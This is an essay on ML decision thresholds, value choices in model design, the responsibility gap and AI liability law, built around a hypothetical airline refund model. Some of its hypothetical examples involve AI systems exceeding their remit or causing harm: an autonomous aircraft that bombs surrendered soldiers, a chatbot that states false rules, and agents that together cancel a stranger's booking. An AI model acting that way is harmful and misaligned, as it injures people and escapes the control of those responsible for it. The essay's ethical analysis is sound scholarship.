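Suppose staff review every claim that the system flags. Let $p$ be the probability that a claim is fraudulent, $F$ the cost of a false alarm and $M$ the cost of a miss, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the claim then costs $(1-p)F$ on average, and letting it through costs $pM$. Flagging is worth it if

$$(1-p)F < pM, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

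The threshold is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a miss. Jeffrey's decision rule, which is to choose the act with the highest expected value, gives the same threshold.

Now take 1,000 claimants, each correctly scored at 0.3. About 300 of the claims are fraudulent and 700 are honest.

| | A miss costs 4, a false alarm 1 | A miss costs 1, a false alarm 4 |
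|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Cost of flagging everyone | 700 | 2,800 |
| Cost of flagging nobody | 1,200 | 300 |
| Cheaper decision | Flag all 1,000 | Flag nobody |
| Resulting errors | 700 honest claimants flagged | 300 fraudulent claims missed |

The estimates are identical in both columns, and both decisions follow correctly from the costs. Whoever set the costs chose whether 700 honest people would wait for their money or the public would pay 300 fraudulent claims.

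Treating both errors as equally bad is also a choice. It puts the threshold at 0.5, so the system flags nobody. The department would also flag nobody if it tried to make as many correct decisions as possible, since flagging nobody is right 70% of the time and flagging everybody only 30%. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, warns against judging a model by its accuracy, because accuracy counts every error the same.

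By the same formula, a threshold $t$ makes sense only if a miss is $(1-t)/t$ times as bad as a false alarm. A manager who picks 0.1 is acting as if missing a fraud were nine times as bad as delaying an honest claimant, even if she says she has never judged how bad such a delay is.

The threshold also depends on whose costs the department counts. Suppose an unnecessary review costs the department £10 in staff time, and a missed fraud costs it £90 more than a caught one. The threshold is 10/100, or 0.1, and the department flags all 1,000 claimants. If it also counts the wait that an unnecessary review already imposes on an honest claimant, valued at £50, the review costs £60 and the threshold rises to 60/150, or 0.4. The department then flags nobody, although the model and the claimants are the same.

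Rotterdam avoided setting a threshold of this kind by investigating the top 10 percent. Applied to these 1,000 claimants, its rule would send 100 people for investigation, 70 of them honest, and miss 270 frauds. Since all the scores are equal, the choice of which 100 would depend on something irrelevant, such as the order of the file. This is hard to justify by the consequences alone, because if flagging one of these people is worthwhile, so is flagging the rest. A quota makes sense when investigators are limited, but somebody decided how many to employ.

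### From the label to the appeal

The threshold comes late in the process, and Johnson argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that values also enter earlier, through choices in the design of the learning program, so they aren't confined to the data and the final decisions. Sterkenburg agrees, but thinks some of the arguments for this are too quick, because engineers also have good reasons that concern only accuracy. An engineer may assume that similar cases have similar outcomes simply because they believe it is true. He also insists that engineers make these choices, not the algorithm.

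The first decision is whether to predict at all. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses the Fragile Families Challenge, in which research teams competed to predict how people's lives would turn out and did rather badly. It points out that officials who wrongly conclude from this result that such outcomes are unpredictable may give up on useful policies, while officials who wrongly conclude that they are predictable may spend public money on algorithms that fail the people they were meant to help.

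After officials decide to use a model, they and its builders make five more choices, roughly in this order: what to predict, which data to use, which loss to minimize, who will see the score, and whether to allow an appeal.

#### What to predict

In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of a commercial algorithm that American health providers used to select patients with complex needs for extra help. Its designers had it predict the cost of each patient's care, assuming that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients. Suppose two women have the same illnesses, but one's care costs $8,000 a year and the other's costs $5,000 because she struggles to get appointments. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the first woman as needier.

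According to *Digital health promotion*, the algorithm gave Black patients the same risk level as White patients who were less sick. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* reports the researchers' calculation that correcting this would have raised the share of extra help going to Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) notes that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups. An engineer who checked only whether its estimates matched the bills would have found nothing wrong. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* stresses that the findings came from one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The figures may therefore not hold elsewhere, but anyone who predicts something easy to measure in place of what they care about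 runs the same risk. Rotterdam's "yes fraud" label, which also covered honest mistakes, is another example.

#### Which data

Sterkenburg's example is a 1989 program that learned to read handwritten digits from zip codes on mail passing through Buffalo, New York. Its builders noted that it failed on some writing styles missing from the training set. Somebody had to judge that Buffalo's mail was representative enough, and the consequence of being wrong was presumably some misread digits. Rotterdam's training data came from past investigations, so it could not include fraud by people nobody had ever suspected. The model therefore learned partly from earlier officials' decisions about whom to suspect.

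#### Which loss

The loss determines how heavily training penalizes each kind of error. Karaca describes a bank that trains a model to sort credit applicants into low and high risk. If the bank cares more about security than about winning customers, it can set a higher penalty for accepting a bad risk than for rejecting a good one. A different ratio of penalties produces different weights, and so a different model. His example model answers only "accept" or "reject". Jeffrey's advice is no use to anyone who receives that answer, because the answer already reflects the bank's priorities and doesn't include a probability to which they could apply their own.

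The same thing can happen, less visibly, in a model that does report probabilities. Suppose the builders of a fraud model use the cross-entropy loss but count every fraudulent claim four times, because they think a miss is four times as bad. Where 30% of claims are really fraudulent, the loss is now lowest at

$$\frac{4 \times 0.3}{4 \times 0.3 + 0.7} \approx 0.63.$$

If staff then flag everything above 0.5, they make the same decisions as they would with unadjusted probabilities and a threshold of 0.2. But a colleague who thinks the actual probability of fraud is 0.63 rather than 0.3 will be badly misled, and if she also lowers the threshold because misses are serious, she counts their seriousness twice. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) discusses the related question of whether high stakes should change how much evidence an AI system needs before it believes something, or change its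 probabilities directly, and favours the first. The fraud example gives a practical reason to agree, because leaving the probability at 0.3 lets the next user choose a threshold based on how serious she thinks each kind of error is.

Builders also have to decide what it means to treat groups equally, and some of the options conflict. Sterkenburg recounts the dispute over COMPAS, a system for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. Critics objected that its rates of false positives and false negatives differed between groups. Later work showed that COMPAS met another standard, under which people with the same score reoffend at roughly the same rate whatever their group. Except in trivial cases, no system can meet that standard and also have equal error rates across groups.

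Suppose a score has two levels, and in every group 60% of people with a high score reoffend and 10% of people with a low score do. In the first group, 50 out of 100 people reoffend, so 80 must have a high score. In the second, 20 out of 100 reoffend, so 20 must have a high score. A high score means the same thing in both groups, but it is given to 32 of the 50 people in the first group who don't reoffend (64%) and only 8 of the 80 in the second (10%). Better arithmetic won't remove this difference, so somebody has to decide whether it matters more that a score means the same thing in both groups or that people who don't reoffend are equally likely to get a high score in each.

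#### Whom to show the score

DWP does not tell the employee who reviews a request for an advance how the request scored. The developers of a child-welfare tool described in *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) gave practitioners some information about the score. Their model estimated whether returning a child to the family would succeed. They set three cut-offs themselves and showed practitioners only which of four risk tiers a case fell into, partly because people choosing their own cut-offs would choose different ones.

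This is nearly the reverse of Jeffrey's proposal. He wanted the doctor and the vet to apply different standards because they had different things at stake. Two social workers deciding about similar children have the same things at stake, and a family's future shouldn't depend on which of them gets the file. But the tiers lose information, so a worker with a good reason for extra caution can't tell whether a case is in the middle of its tier or just below the next one.

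#### Whether to allow an appeal

An appeal can reduce the harm of a wrongful refusal. If a wrongful refusal does 4 units of harm and a missed fraud does 1, the threshold for refusing a claim is 0.8. If a quick appeal reduces the harm of a wrongful refusal to 1, the threshold falls to 0.5. Officials who offer a good appeal can therefore justify acting on weaker evidence, but only if people who were wrongly refused actually appeal, and some will be too ill, busy or discouraged. Appeals are also one of the few ways for a department to discover its false alarms. DWP's fairness assessment relied on staff refusals, so an honest claimant who gives up looks the same in it as a fraudster who has been caught.

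### When no person stands in between

In the examples so far, somebody has received a score and acted on it, but a chatbot's customer receives a sentence. Moffatt read that he could claim the reduced fare within 90 days, with no probability attached, so he could not weigh the probability against the consequences of being wrong, as Jeffrey's doctor and vet do. If the chatbot was a language model, it may have assigned probability to several rules, but the text on his screen stated only one.

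Douglas objected to leaving users of science to deal with the consequences of error, partly because scientists have authority. People often rely on what scientists affirm and may be harmed if it is false. A chatbot on a company's website has some of this authority, even if no one thinks it can affirm anything. If customers never see how uncertain its answers are, the people who built and installed it have to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable.

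People usually make these choices through training and instructions. The confidence threshold in Kalai and colleagues' scoring proposal, $k/(1+k)$, follows the same threshold formula, where $k$ is the penalty for a wrong answer and 1 is the loss from withholding a right one. Training for tests that don't penalize wrong answers sets the threshold at zero, so it can treat false answers as harmless even if nobody decided that they are.

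A single penalty for every question would bring back the problem of the child and the monkey. One customer asks about bereavement fares out of curiosity, while another is about to spend $1,600. The developer of a general-purpose model can't tell them apart, but the airline has a good idea which questions involve money. It could have the chatbot quote the published rule for those and pass anything else to an employee.

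The chatbot could also write "I'm about 70% sure", which would return the decision to the customer. Rudner's rejoinder is strong here. The model produces the words "70%" in the same way as any others, so they help only if they are well calibrated. Somebody has to test how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and decide whether the match is close enough. How close it needs to be depends on what customers will do with the number.

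Once a model has tools, even the customer's chance to doubt the answer disappears, because the refund model pays or refuses the claim itself. An airline can set the threshold in the surrounding program, for instance by sending every claim above $200 to an employee. It can also set it in the instructions, by telling the model to pay when in doubt, though the model's training then largely determines what counts as doubt. If the airline does neither, the balance between wrongful payments and wrongful refusals will come from whatever the developers happened to reward, perhaps on tasks unrelated to refunds. This last option is riskier at scale, because the model may process a thousand claims before the first complaint arrives, while an employee who misjudges the balance gets only her own cases wrong until a colleague notices.

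A threshold can be measured even if nobody wrote it down. Investigators could give the refund model many claims with known probabilities of being invalid and see at what probability it stops paying. Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models come closer to acting on a threshold, which suggests that there would often be such a point. If the model pays when the probability is below 0.2 and refuses when it is above, it behaves as though a wrongful payment were four times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

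Someone who thinks the refund model has intentions might say that the model chose this ratio. Sterkenburg would say that only the engineers' choices are at issue, and he doubts that it means much to talk of an algorithm's own choices. The airline is in much the same position either way. It could have run the test before letting the model issue refunds, and if it disliked the result, it could have changed the instructions or put an employee back in the process. If it didn't run the test, somebody at the airline still chose to let the model pay and refuse claims without finding out the ratio, even though nobody there chose four to one. Whether that is enough to blame them depends on what they could have known and controlled.

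## Can people be responsible for an error that nobody intended or foresaw?

Nobody at the airline can tell in advance which claims its refund model will wrongly refuse. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that it is unjust to hold people responsible for what a machine does if they had too little control over it. He expected that learning machines would cause more and more harm over which nobody had enough control, and he called these cases the responsibility gap. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) made a similar argument about autonomous weapons.

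### From the candle to the learning machine

Matthias explained that an ordinary machine's operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing what the machine will do. Everybody knows how a candle behaves, so someone who burns down his house with one is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected that.

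Suppose the lifts in an office tower learn the building's traffic by trial and error. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The building's owner used the lifts as intended. The manufacturer supplied a sound program, but the lifts have since changed their own settings. The manufacturer also could not have prevented all such errors, because the lifts learn partly by making them.

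Matthias's and Sparrow's reasoning can be put in five steps:

1. The people who make and use a learning system can neither predict nor control what it does in a particular case.
2. People are to blame for a harm only if they could predict and control what caused it.
3. So the makers and users are not to blame when the system does harm.
4. The machine is not to blame either.
5. So nobody is to blame, even if we would blame a person who had done the same thing.

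Sparrow imagined an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has identified them correctly, but perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow argued that the programmers are not to blame unless they were negligent, because an autonomous machine can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. The officer who sent the aircraft did not choose its target, and nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer. Since a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

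The two arguments rely on different facts about the machine. Matthias's argument requires only that people cannot predict or control it. Sparrow thinks that unpredictability alone would not excuse the officer. A shell from a long-range gun may also land in the wrong place, and the officer who orders the shot is responsible for the people it kills. The aircraft is different only if it chooses targets for reasons of its own, so Sparrow's argument is stronger the more a machine resembles an agent. If such machines intend nothing, as Keshet claims about language models, then by Sparrow's comparison the officer is responsible and there is no responsibility gap.

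### Control without prediction

Matthias's lifts keep learning while people ride in them, whereas the refund model's weights stay the same all week. Its developers can therefore test the same network that will handle the claims. But they still can't predict every output, because they can test only a sample of what customers might write and can't work out the model's other responses by reading billions of weights.

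People may be able to control some outputs that they cannot predict. A manufacturer that cannot predict where its lifts will go can add a rule that sends one to any floor where somebody has waited five minutes. In another of Matthias's examples, a robot dog learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, and it injures a child. Even if nobody could have foreseen the gallop, anyone could foresee that a machine moving around a family's flat might hit a child, and limiting its speed would have reduced the danger.

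Limits like these work best for things that a simple program can measure, such as speed, waiting time or the size of a payment. But it is much harder to write a rule that blocks every misleading sentence about bereavement fares and lets the accurate ones through. Matthias's argument is therefore stronger for a chatbot than for the lifts in his own example.

Matthias also discusses a system that looks for lung cancer in biopsies where no experienced pathologist is available. Its builders made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms in return. Matthias says they did the best they could, so they are not responsible when a healthy patient is told she has cancer. But they chose which kind of error would be more common, as someone does when setting the threshold for a fraud score. They may deserve praise for that choice, and it would be odd to praise them for it if they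 hadn't controlled it.

Systems that act over many steps are harder to control in this way. An essay on AIhub, a website about AI research, argues that these systems act faster than human overseers can intervene, and that legal rules designed for human decisions made one after another do not fit the failures of several interacting agents. An employee can't approve each step at that speed, but the airline decides how many refunds the model may issue before somebody looks at them, and whether staff can reverse them.

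Matthias could object, as he did about the cancer system, that supervision defeats the purpose of such machines, since a clinic with a pathologist on hand would not need the system. This objection applies to checking every step, but not to a daily limit on payments. Interaction between agents is a more serious problem for the airline. If a customer's own AI agent negotiates with the refund model, the result depends on two systems that their makers may never have tested together.

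### A hundred errors a month

Suppose tests show that the refund model wrongly refuses 2% of valid claims, and that it handles 5,000 valid claims a month. The airline should expect $5{,}000 \times 0.02 = 100$ wrongful refusals a month. If the errors are independent, the number will almost certainly be between 70 and 130, and the probability of a month without any is $0.98^{5000}$, or about $10^{-44}$. The managers can therefore foresee roughly how many customers will be wrongly refused, even though they can't predict which ones.

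Matthias considered this reply in a footnote. He accepted that people can predict learning machines statistically, but argued that a figure such as "97% of elevators operate within 1% of their optimal performance" does not guarantee that no errors will occur, so it doesn't help decide who is responsible. But blame doesn't seem to require that kind of certainty. A man who drops bricks from a bridge onto a busy road is not excused because he doesn't know which car he will hit, or whether he will hit one at all.

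Knowing the rate is not enough for blame, however. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) mentions a medical dye to which 1–3% of patients in one study had extreme reactions. If doctors use the dye because its benefits justify the risk, they do not wrong a patient who reacts badly. The paper also describes the statistical standards that let a factory ship a batch with, say, 2.5% of the items defective. Someone who denies that there is a responsibility gap could argue that an AI system that diagnoses cancer correctly 97.5% of the time meets a similar standard.

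This suggests a dilemma for defenders of the gap. If the risk was justified, the harm is a misfortune and nobody needs to be blamed for it. If it was not justified, the people who knowingly took it are to blame. Matthias accepts something like the first half for an ordinary accident. He says that when a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost.

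But the dilemma arises only if people know the error rate. A figure from last year's claims may no longer hold once the airline changes its fares, and nobody has a figure for a task an agent has never attempted. And the 2% includes only the kinds of error the testers looked for.

### Carelessness

People can be to blame for harm that they neither intended nor expected. Someone is reckless if she knowingly takes a serious and unjustified risk. She is negligent if she takes less care than a reasonable person would have, even if she never thought of the danger.

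In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the legal idea of negligence as a formula. A precaution is required if its burden $B$ is less than the probability of harm $P$ multiplied by the loss $L$:

$$B < PL.$$

If a precaution reduces the probability of harm without eliminating it, $P$ should be the size of the reduction. Suppose that having an employee check each claim would cost $4 and lower the probability of a wrongful refusal from 2% to 0.5%. If a wrongful refusal costs a customer $400 on average, the check prevents an expected loss of $0.015 \times 400 = 6$ dollars, so the airline is negligent if it omits the check. If the average loss is $200, the check prevents only $3 of loss, and by this formula the airline may omit it. Critics can object that the formula doesn't account for who pays, since the airline saves the $4 while its customers bear the loss.

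The table applies these ideas to four cases.

| What goes wrong | What people knew, or could have known | Is anyone to blame? |
|---|---|---|
| The refund model wrongly refuses 2% of claims, and no reasonable check would lower the rate | The rate | Not if using the model was justified |
| It wrongly refuses 2%, and managers rejected a check that was clearly worthwhile | The rate and the benefit of the check | Yes, for recklessness |
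| It refuses every claim with a foreign death certificate | Nobody knew, but an ordinary test would have revealed it | Yes, for negligence |
| It exchanges messages with a customer's AI agent, and together they cancel a stranger's booking | Nobody knew, and no reasonable test would have revealed it | No, on the usual conditions for blame |

The case of the foreign death certificates is disputed. If it never occurred to the developer to test one, she did not decide to leave it out. Some philosophers think people deserve blame for such an oversight only if it results from something they did knowingly. The usual example is a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car when it crashes but could control whether he drank before driving. Someone in a company has often made a similar decision, such as a manager who cut the testing from six weeks to one. If nobody made such a decision, these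 philosophers would say nobody is to blame, although a court might still find the company negligent.

The cancelled booking is the best case for a gap, but it may not remain one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts how a programmer released an early computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and it spread much faster than he expected. The computer scientist Batya Friedman asked whether he had really been negligent, given how little experience anyone had with worms. Nobody would accept inexperience as an excuse for releasing one now. Similarly, once one pair of agents has cancelled a stranger's booking, other airlines ought to test for it. A defender of the gap can answer that this doesn't help the first victim, and that companies may release new kinds of system before anyone has learned how the old ones fail.

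### Can the machine take the blame away?

Sparrow argues that we can't blame the machine because blame implies the possibility of punishment, and punishment requires suffering. The suffering must move us, so that we would feel we owed the machine something if we discovered it was innocent. He doubts that any machine will ever meet this condition. But people blame companies, and courts fine them, even though companies can't suffer either. Sparrow's supporters could reply that a company consists of people who can suffer, whereas the aircraft does not.

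Even if the machine were to blame, its makers might be too. Sparrow holds that nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does. This seems too strong, because one agent's responsibility need not reduce another's. If a shopkeeper gives her keys to a man she knows is a thief, and he steals other people's property from the shop, he is to blame for the theft and she is to blame for trusting him with that property.

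Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers. Child soldiers make their own decisions in battle, so their commanders do not fully control them, but the children are too young to bear full responsibility. He concludes that it is hard to say who is responsible for the killings they commit. Yet most people think the commanders who arm these children are obviously very much to blame, and more so because the children are hard to control. Sparrow could say that the commanders are to blame for sending children into battle, but not for each death that follows. That would preserve a narrow responsibility gap, in which people are very much to blame for deploying an autonomous weapon but nobody decided to kill the particular soldiers it killed.

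Sparrow argues that this decision matters because the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were. An officer can explain why she sent the aircraft, but not why it bombed men who had surrendered. The airline's customers have a weaker version of the same complaint about its refund model. A manager can explain why the airline uses the model, but that doesn't tell a bereaved customer why the model refused her claim.

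### The lorry driver

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over and kills a child through no fault of his own, being sober and attentive and having working brakes. A passer-by who saw the accident would feel dreadful, but the driver would feel something more because he was the one who killed the child. Williams called this feeling agent-regret, which differs from guilt because the driver did nothing wrong. Friends would rightly tell him that it wasn't his fault, but they would be troubled if he agreed at once and carried on with his day.

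Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, argues that designers of autonomous systems have a duty to take responsibility for their systems even if they are not to blame for the harm those systems cause. He describes designers as morally entangled with what their systems do, and treats this as a form of vicarious responsibility, responsibility for what somebody or something else has done. A designer who accepts this responsibility would help put things right without pretending to have been careless.

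Lang and colleagues reach a similar view from a medical case. A radiologist thinks that a tumour may be malignant, but an AI system, which is more accurate than he is, classifies it as benign. He defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies. It is difficult to blame him for following the better evidence. Lang and colleagues argue that doctors, hospitals, programmers and their companies should each voluntarily take on some responsibility for such errors, so that no single person has to bear all of it. But a company could decline, and it is not clear what the patient's family could then say to it, given that nobody was at fault.

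Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that these people already have some responsibility, whether or not they volunteer for it. He understands responsibility as answerability. People are answerable for something if others can properly ask them to explain and justify their part in it. According to Kiener, anyone who causes a harm they had an obligation to guard against is answerable for it, even if they took every precaution. Drivers have an obligation to guard against hitting pedestrians, so the lorry driver is answerable to the child's parents. He owes them an explanation, even if he can say little more than that he took care and could not stop in time.

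Kiener defends this with an idea from the philosopher John Gardner. If a father has good reason to take his children to the beach but fails to, the reason remains, even if he could not help failing. He should take them tomorrow, or at least apologize. Likewise, the driver's reason to protect pedestrians still applies after he has hit one. The next best thing he can do is face the parents, since walking away would treat their child's death as no concern of his. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of our reactions to the case and admits it is not conclusive proof.

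Kiener's opponents can explain the same reactions differently. As Kiener acknowledges, David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the accident reflects nothing about the driver's. Perhaps ordinary decency requires the driver to speak to the parents, as it would any witness with useful information, only more strongly. Kiener has to maintain that the parents have a right to demand an answer from the driver in particular. Many people would agree with Kiener, because the driver is connected to the child's death in a way that no witness is.

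### Too many people to ask

Kiener concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. In one of his examples, Carol has written software that makes a self-driving car accelerate when the road looks clear, and it sometimes mistakes a break in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, though how strong their obligation is may depend on how much they contributed. The testers, regulators and safety consultants may be answerable too. An engineer whose backup system would have failed, but was never used, is not.

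Kiener accepts that this creates a practical problem, because the victims cannot question everyone and it would be arbitrary to pick only a few people. The difficulty is older than AI. In the 1980s, a computer-controlled radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causes included software errors, poor testing, a badly designed interface and inadequate follow-up of accident reports. The investigators found it hard to blame any single person, because each failure might have been harmless without the others. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

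Mihaela Constantinescu and Muel Kaptein (2025) apply the problem of many hands to language models inside organizations. They argue for examining how many agents interact at different levels instead of searching for one culprit. At the airline, for instance, the model's developer may know how often it outputs rules that don't exist, while the customer-service team knows which rules cost people money. If neither tells the other, each may have acted reasonably given what it knew. The manager who should have arranged for them to talk might then be the one to blame, even though she neither wrote the code nor saw a claim.

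The obvious objection to Kiener is that he does not address the problem Matthias and Sparrow raised. They were looking for somebody to blame, and an apology from forty blameless people does not provide one. Kiener replies that an absence of blame is a gap only if blame is needed. Nobody is to blame for the movements of the planets, for example, and that leaves no responsibility gap. If the people involved explain themselves, and investigators blame those who turn out to be at fault, he does not see what further blame would achieve.

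His reply works well for the refund model. A customer whose claim was wrongly refused needs her money, an explanation and some assurance that it won't happen again. The reply works less well for the bombed soldiers, whose families may feel that a deliberate killing requires someone more culpable than a series of careful engineers. But this reaction may depend on seeing the aircraft as a murderer. If it only carried out a calculation, the killing was terrible but nobody deliberately chose it, and the families' demand for a culprit may be impossible to satisfy.

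Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates its own responsibility gap. He describes moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process that can accommodate new technological entities. The history of the computer worm supports him, since standards of care changed. His opponents may worry that a flexible practice could adapt unfairly, for instance by always blaming the most junior employee who worked on the case. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, suggest that much of the disagreement repeats old disputes in the theory of responsibility. They seem right about negligence and the lorry driver. Philosophers who disagree about whether an unwitting mistake can deserve blame will also disagree about the refund model, however well they understand how it works.

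### Might a gap be worth having?

Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) argue in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* that a responsibility gap would have at least one advantage, although most participants in this debate assume it would be a bad thing. They imagine a government choosing between officials and an AI system to decide who receives financial aid. Both make the same number and kinds of errors, so applicants wrongly lose just as much money either way. If officials decide, some of them are responsible for wronging applicants, but if the machine decides and there is a gap, no official has done wrong.

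Being responsible for wrongdoing can lead to punishment and guilt. Munch and colleagues argue that it is also bad in itself. They ask the reader to imagine that her daughter Anna and another girl, Dora, have both died in a fight in which one attacked and the other only defended herself. Nobody else will ever find out who the attacker was, and neither girl can suffer any consequences. The reader would still hope that it was not Anna. If so, it is worse for a person to have done wrong, even if she never suffers any consequences for it.

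John Danaher argued that machines could relieve people of the psychological burden of tragic choices. Munch and colleagues' later argument also covers people who feel no burden. They describe two racist recruiters, one who enjoys rejecting black applicants and one who does it out of habit. They argue that replacing both with a machine would benefit the recruiters as well as the applicants.

They consider the objection that machines would also prevent people from being responsible for good decisions, and answer that avoiding wrongdoing can matter more than accumulating good deeds. For example, a person would rather assess two job applications correctly than assess three correctly and reject a fourth out of prejudice, even if a simple tally gave both outcomes the same score.

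Munch and colleagues claim only that this is one reason in favour of a gap, which other reasons may outweigh. In the aid example, they may underestimate those other reasons. An applicant who faces an official can ask her to reconsider, and the prospect of blame gives the official a motive to be careful. If removing that motive raised the error rate even slightly, applicants would suffer more errors so that officials could have clear consciences. Munch and colleagues also set aside a difficulty with creating a gap on purpose. A government that installs a machine so that nobody will be to blame for wrongful refusals knows that there will be some and could have chosen otherwise, so the government itself seems to meet the conditions for blame that the machine was supposed to remove.

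### Fault without a mind

Courts must decide cases while philosophers still disagree about these questions, but they often don't need the answers. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English farmer had built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. The haystack caught fire and the cottages burned down. The farmer's lawyers argued that he had acted to the best of his own judgement, but the court held him to the standard of a person of ordinary prudence, so it did not have to determine how prudent he was capable of being. Lawyers call this an objective standard because it compares what somebody did with what a reasonable person would have done.

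In "The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions" (2024), the American law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose using such standards for AI. The law would treat AI programs as agents that create risks but have no intentions. Courts would ask whether a program's behaviour met an objective standard, and if it did not, the people and companies that design and use the program would be responsible. Ayres and Balkin argue that nobody should owe less care because they used a program instead of a person.

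In American defamation law, a public figure who sues over a false statement usually has to prove that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. If a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a politician, a court that asked whether the chatbot knew the statement was false would have to settle the questions that divide Dennett from Searle. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, the court could instead ask whether the company had taken reasonable steps to reduce the risk of such statements. Someone who believes the chatbot has intentions can also accept this approach as a practical rule about whom to sue.

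The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further in one respect, because an injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless. She has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage she suffered. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and requires courts to consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its release. Matthias's manufacturer therefore could not escape liability just because its lifts had changed their own settings. A court can presume a defect or its effects if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely.

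EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, and the rules apply only to products that go on the market or into service after that date. The EU also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by somebody's fault, but it has withdrawn the proposal, as AIhub's essay points out.

The new directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, with some exceptions for professional use. It would apply if a robot dog injured a child, but it does not cover purely financial loss, so a customer misled by a chatbot about a fare, as Moffatt was, would have to rely on other law. Manufacturers also keep a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made it impossible to discover the defect, though member states can restrict it. This defence brings back part of Matthias's problem, because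 a company might argue that nobody could have discovered how two agents would cancel a stranger's booking.

Liability of this kind determines who pays, and there are good reasons to make a company pay even if everyone in it took care. The company earns money from the product, can insure against the losses and is best placed to make the product safer. None of these reasons implies that anyone did wrong. A careful manufacturer that compensates the injured child is in the lorry driver's position, and its engineers may owe the parents an explanation even after the insurer has paid. Conversely, if managers knew for a year that the refund model was refusing foreign death certificates and did nothing because few customers complained, they are to blame for every refusal in that year, including those for which no court makes the airline pay.

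## Does handing a decision to an algorithm hand over the responsibility?

An airline manager who is too busy to read refund claims can hand over the task of sorting them. She can also hand over the decision, so that the airline pays or refuses as the other party decides. She may most want to hand over the duty to answer for the result, which means explaining it to the customer, admitting a mistake and putting it right. That duty is harder to hand over than the sorting, which the refund model can do, or the decision, which the model in effect makes if its output triggers payments that nobody checks.

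Suppose the manager gives the claims to a human deputy. He can ask what to do about missing death certificates, or turn the job down because he finds the rules unfair. If he accepts it and then refuses claims out of laziness, customers can blame him, but the manager is still responsible for choosing him, for her instructions and for what she did about complaints.

The refund model may write "I'll take care of it" when it receives its instructions, but it has no job or savings to lose if it fails. If Keshet is right, it can't take an act as its own. Even someone who thinks the model is committed to its Monday plan can deny that it has accepted an obligation to anyone. If the model can't accept the duty to answer for the decisions, the manager still has all of that duty, although she may no longer know the reasons for them.

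*Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), Goetze's essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, recalls a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation. The slide read that "a computer can never be held accountable" and therefore must never make a management decision. The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a manager could let a computer decide and account for its decisions herself. But she would need to know enough about those decisions to do so, and Goetze thinks that people who run a system whose decisions nobody can explain should replace it.

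### Who made the rule?

In *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, Alrawashdeh (2023) argues that computers should be allowed to make some decisions but not others. She distinguishes original decisions, such as those a sport's governing body makes when it writes the rules, from derivative decisions, such as those a referee makes when he applies them. In her main example, a nurse sorts emergency patients according to the hospital's guidelines, which treat young women as unlikely to have heart problems. When a woman in her early twenties arrives with chest pain, the nurse places her low in the queue, and she has a heart attack while waiting. If the guidelines overlook cases like hers, the people who wrote them are responsible, not the nurse. Perhaps nobody is responsible, since even the best guidelines will leave some patients waiting too long.

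If a computer replaced a nurse who follows guidelines, responsibility would still lead back to the people who wrote them. Alrawashdeh argues that if a computer made an original decision, there would be nobody to hold responsible. Resentment makes sense only towards agents who grasp moral reasons, and she thinks a computer could not grasp them unless it was conscious and could feel pain. People who have suffered serious harm would lose the chance to look someone in the eye and say "you have wronged me".

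Her distinction works best when somebody wrote the rules down. She admits that the line is often blurry, and learning systems make it blurrier. If an airline tells its refund model to "pay when in doubt" and lets training determine what counts as doubt, part of the rule seems to be an original decision that nobody made. But the manager who chose to let training fill in the rule also made an original decision, and can answer for it. Alrawashdeh reaches a similar conclusion, that computers should decide only when the decision traces back to a person who is willing to take responsibility for it.

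### Laundered decisions

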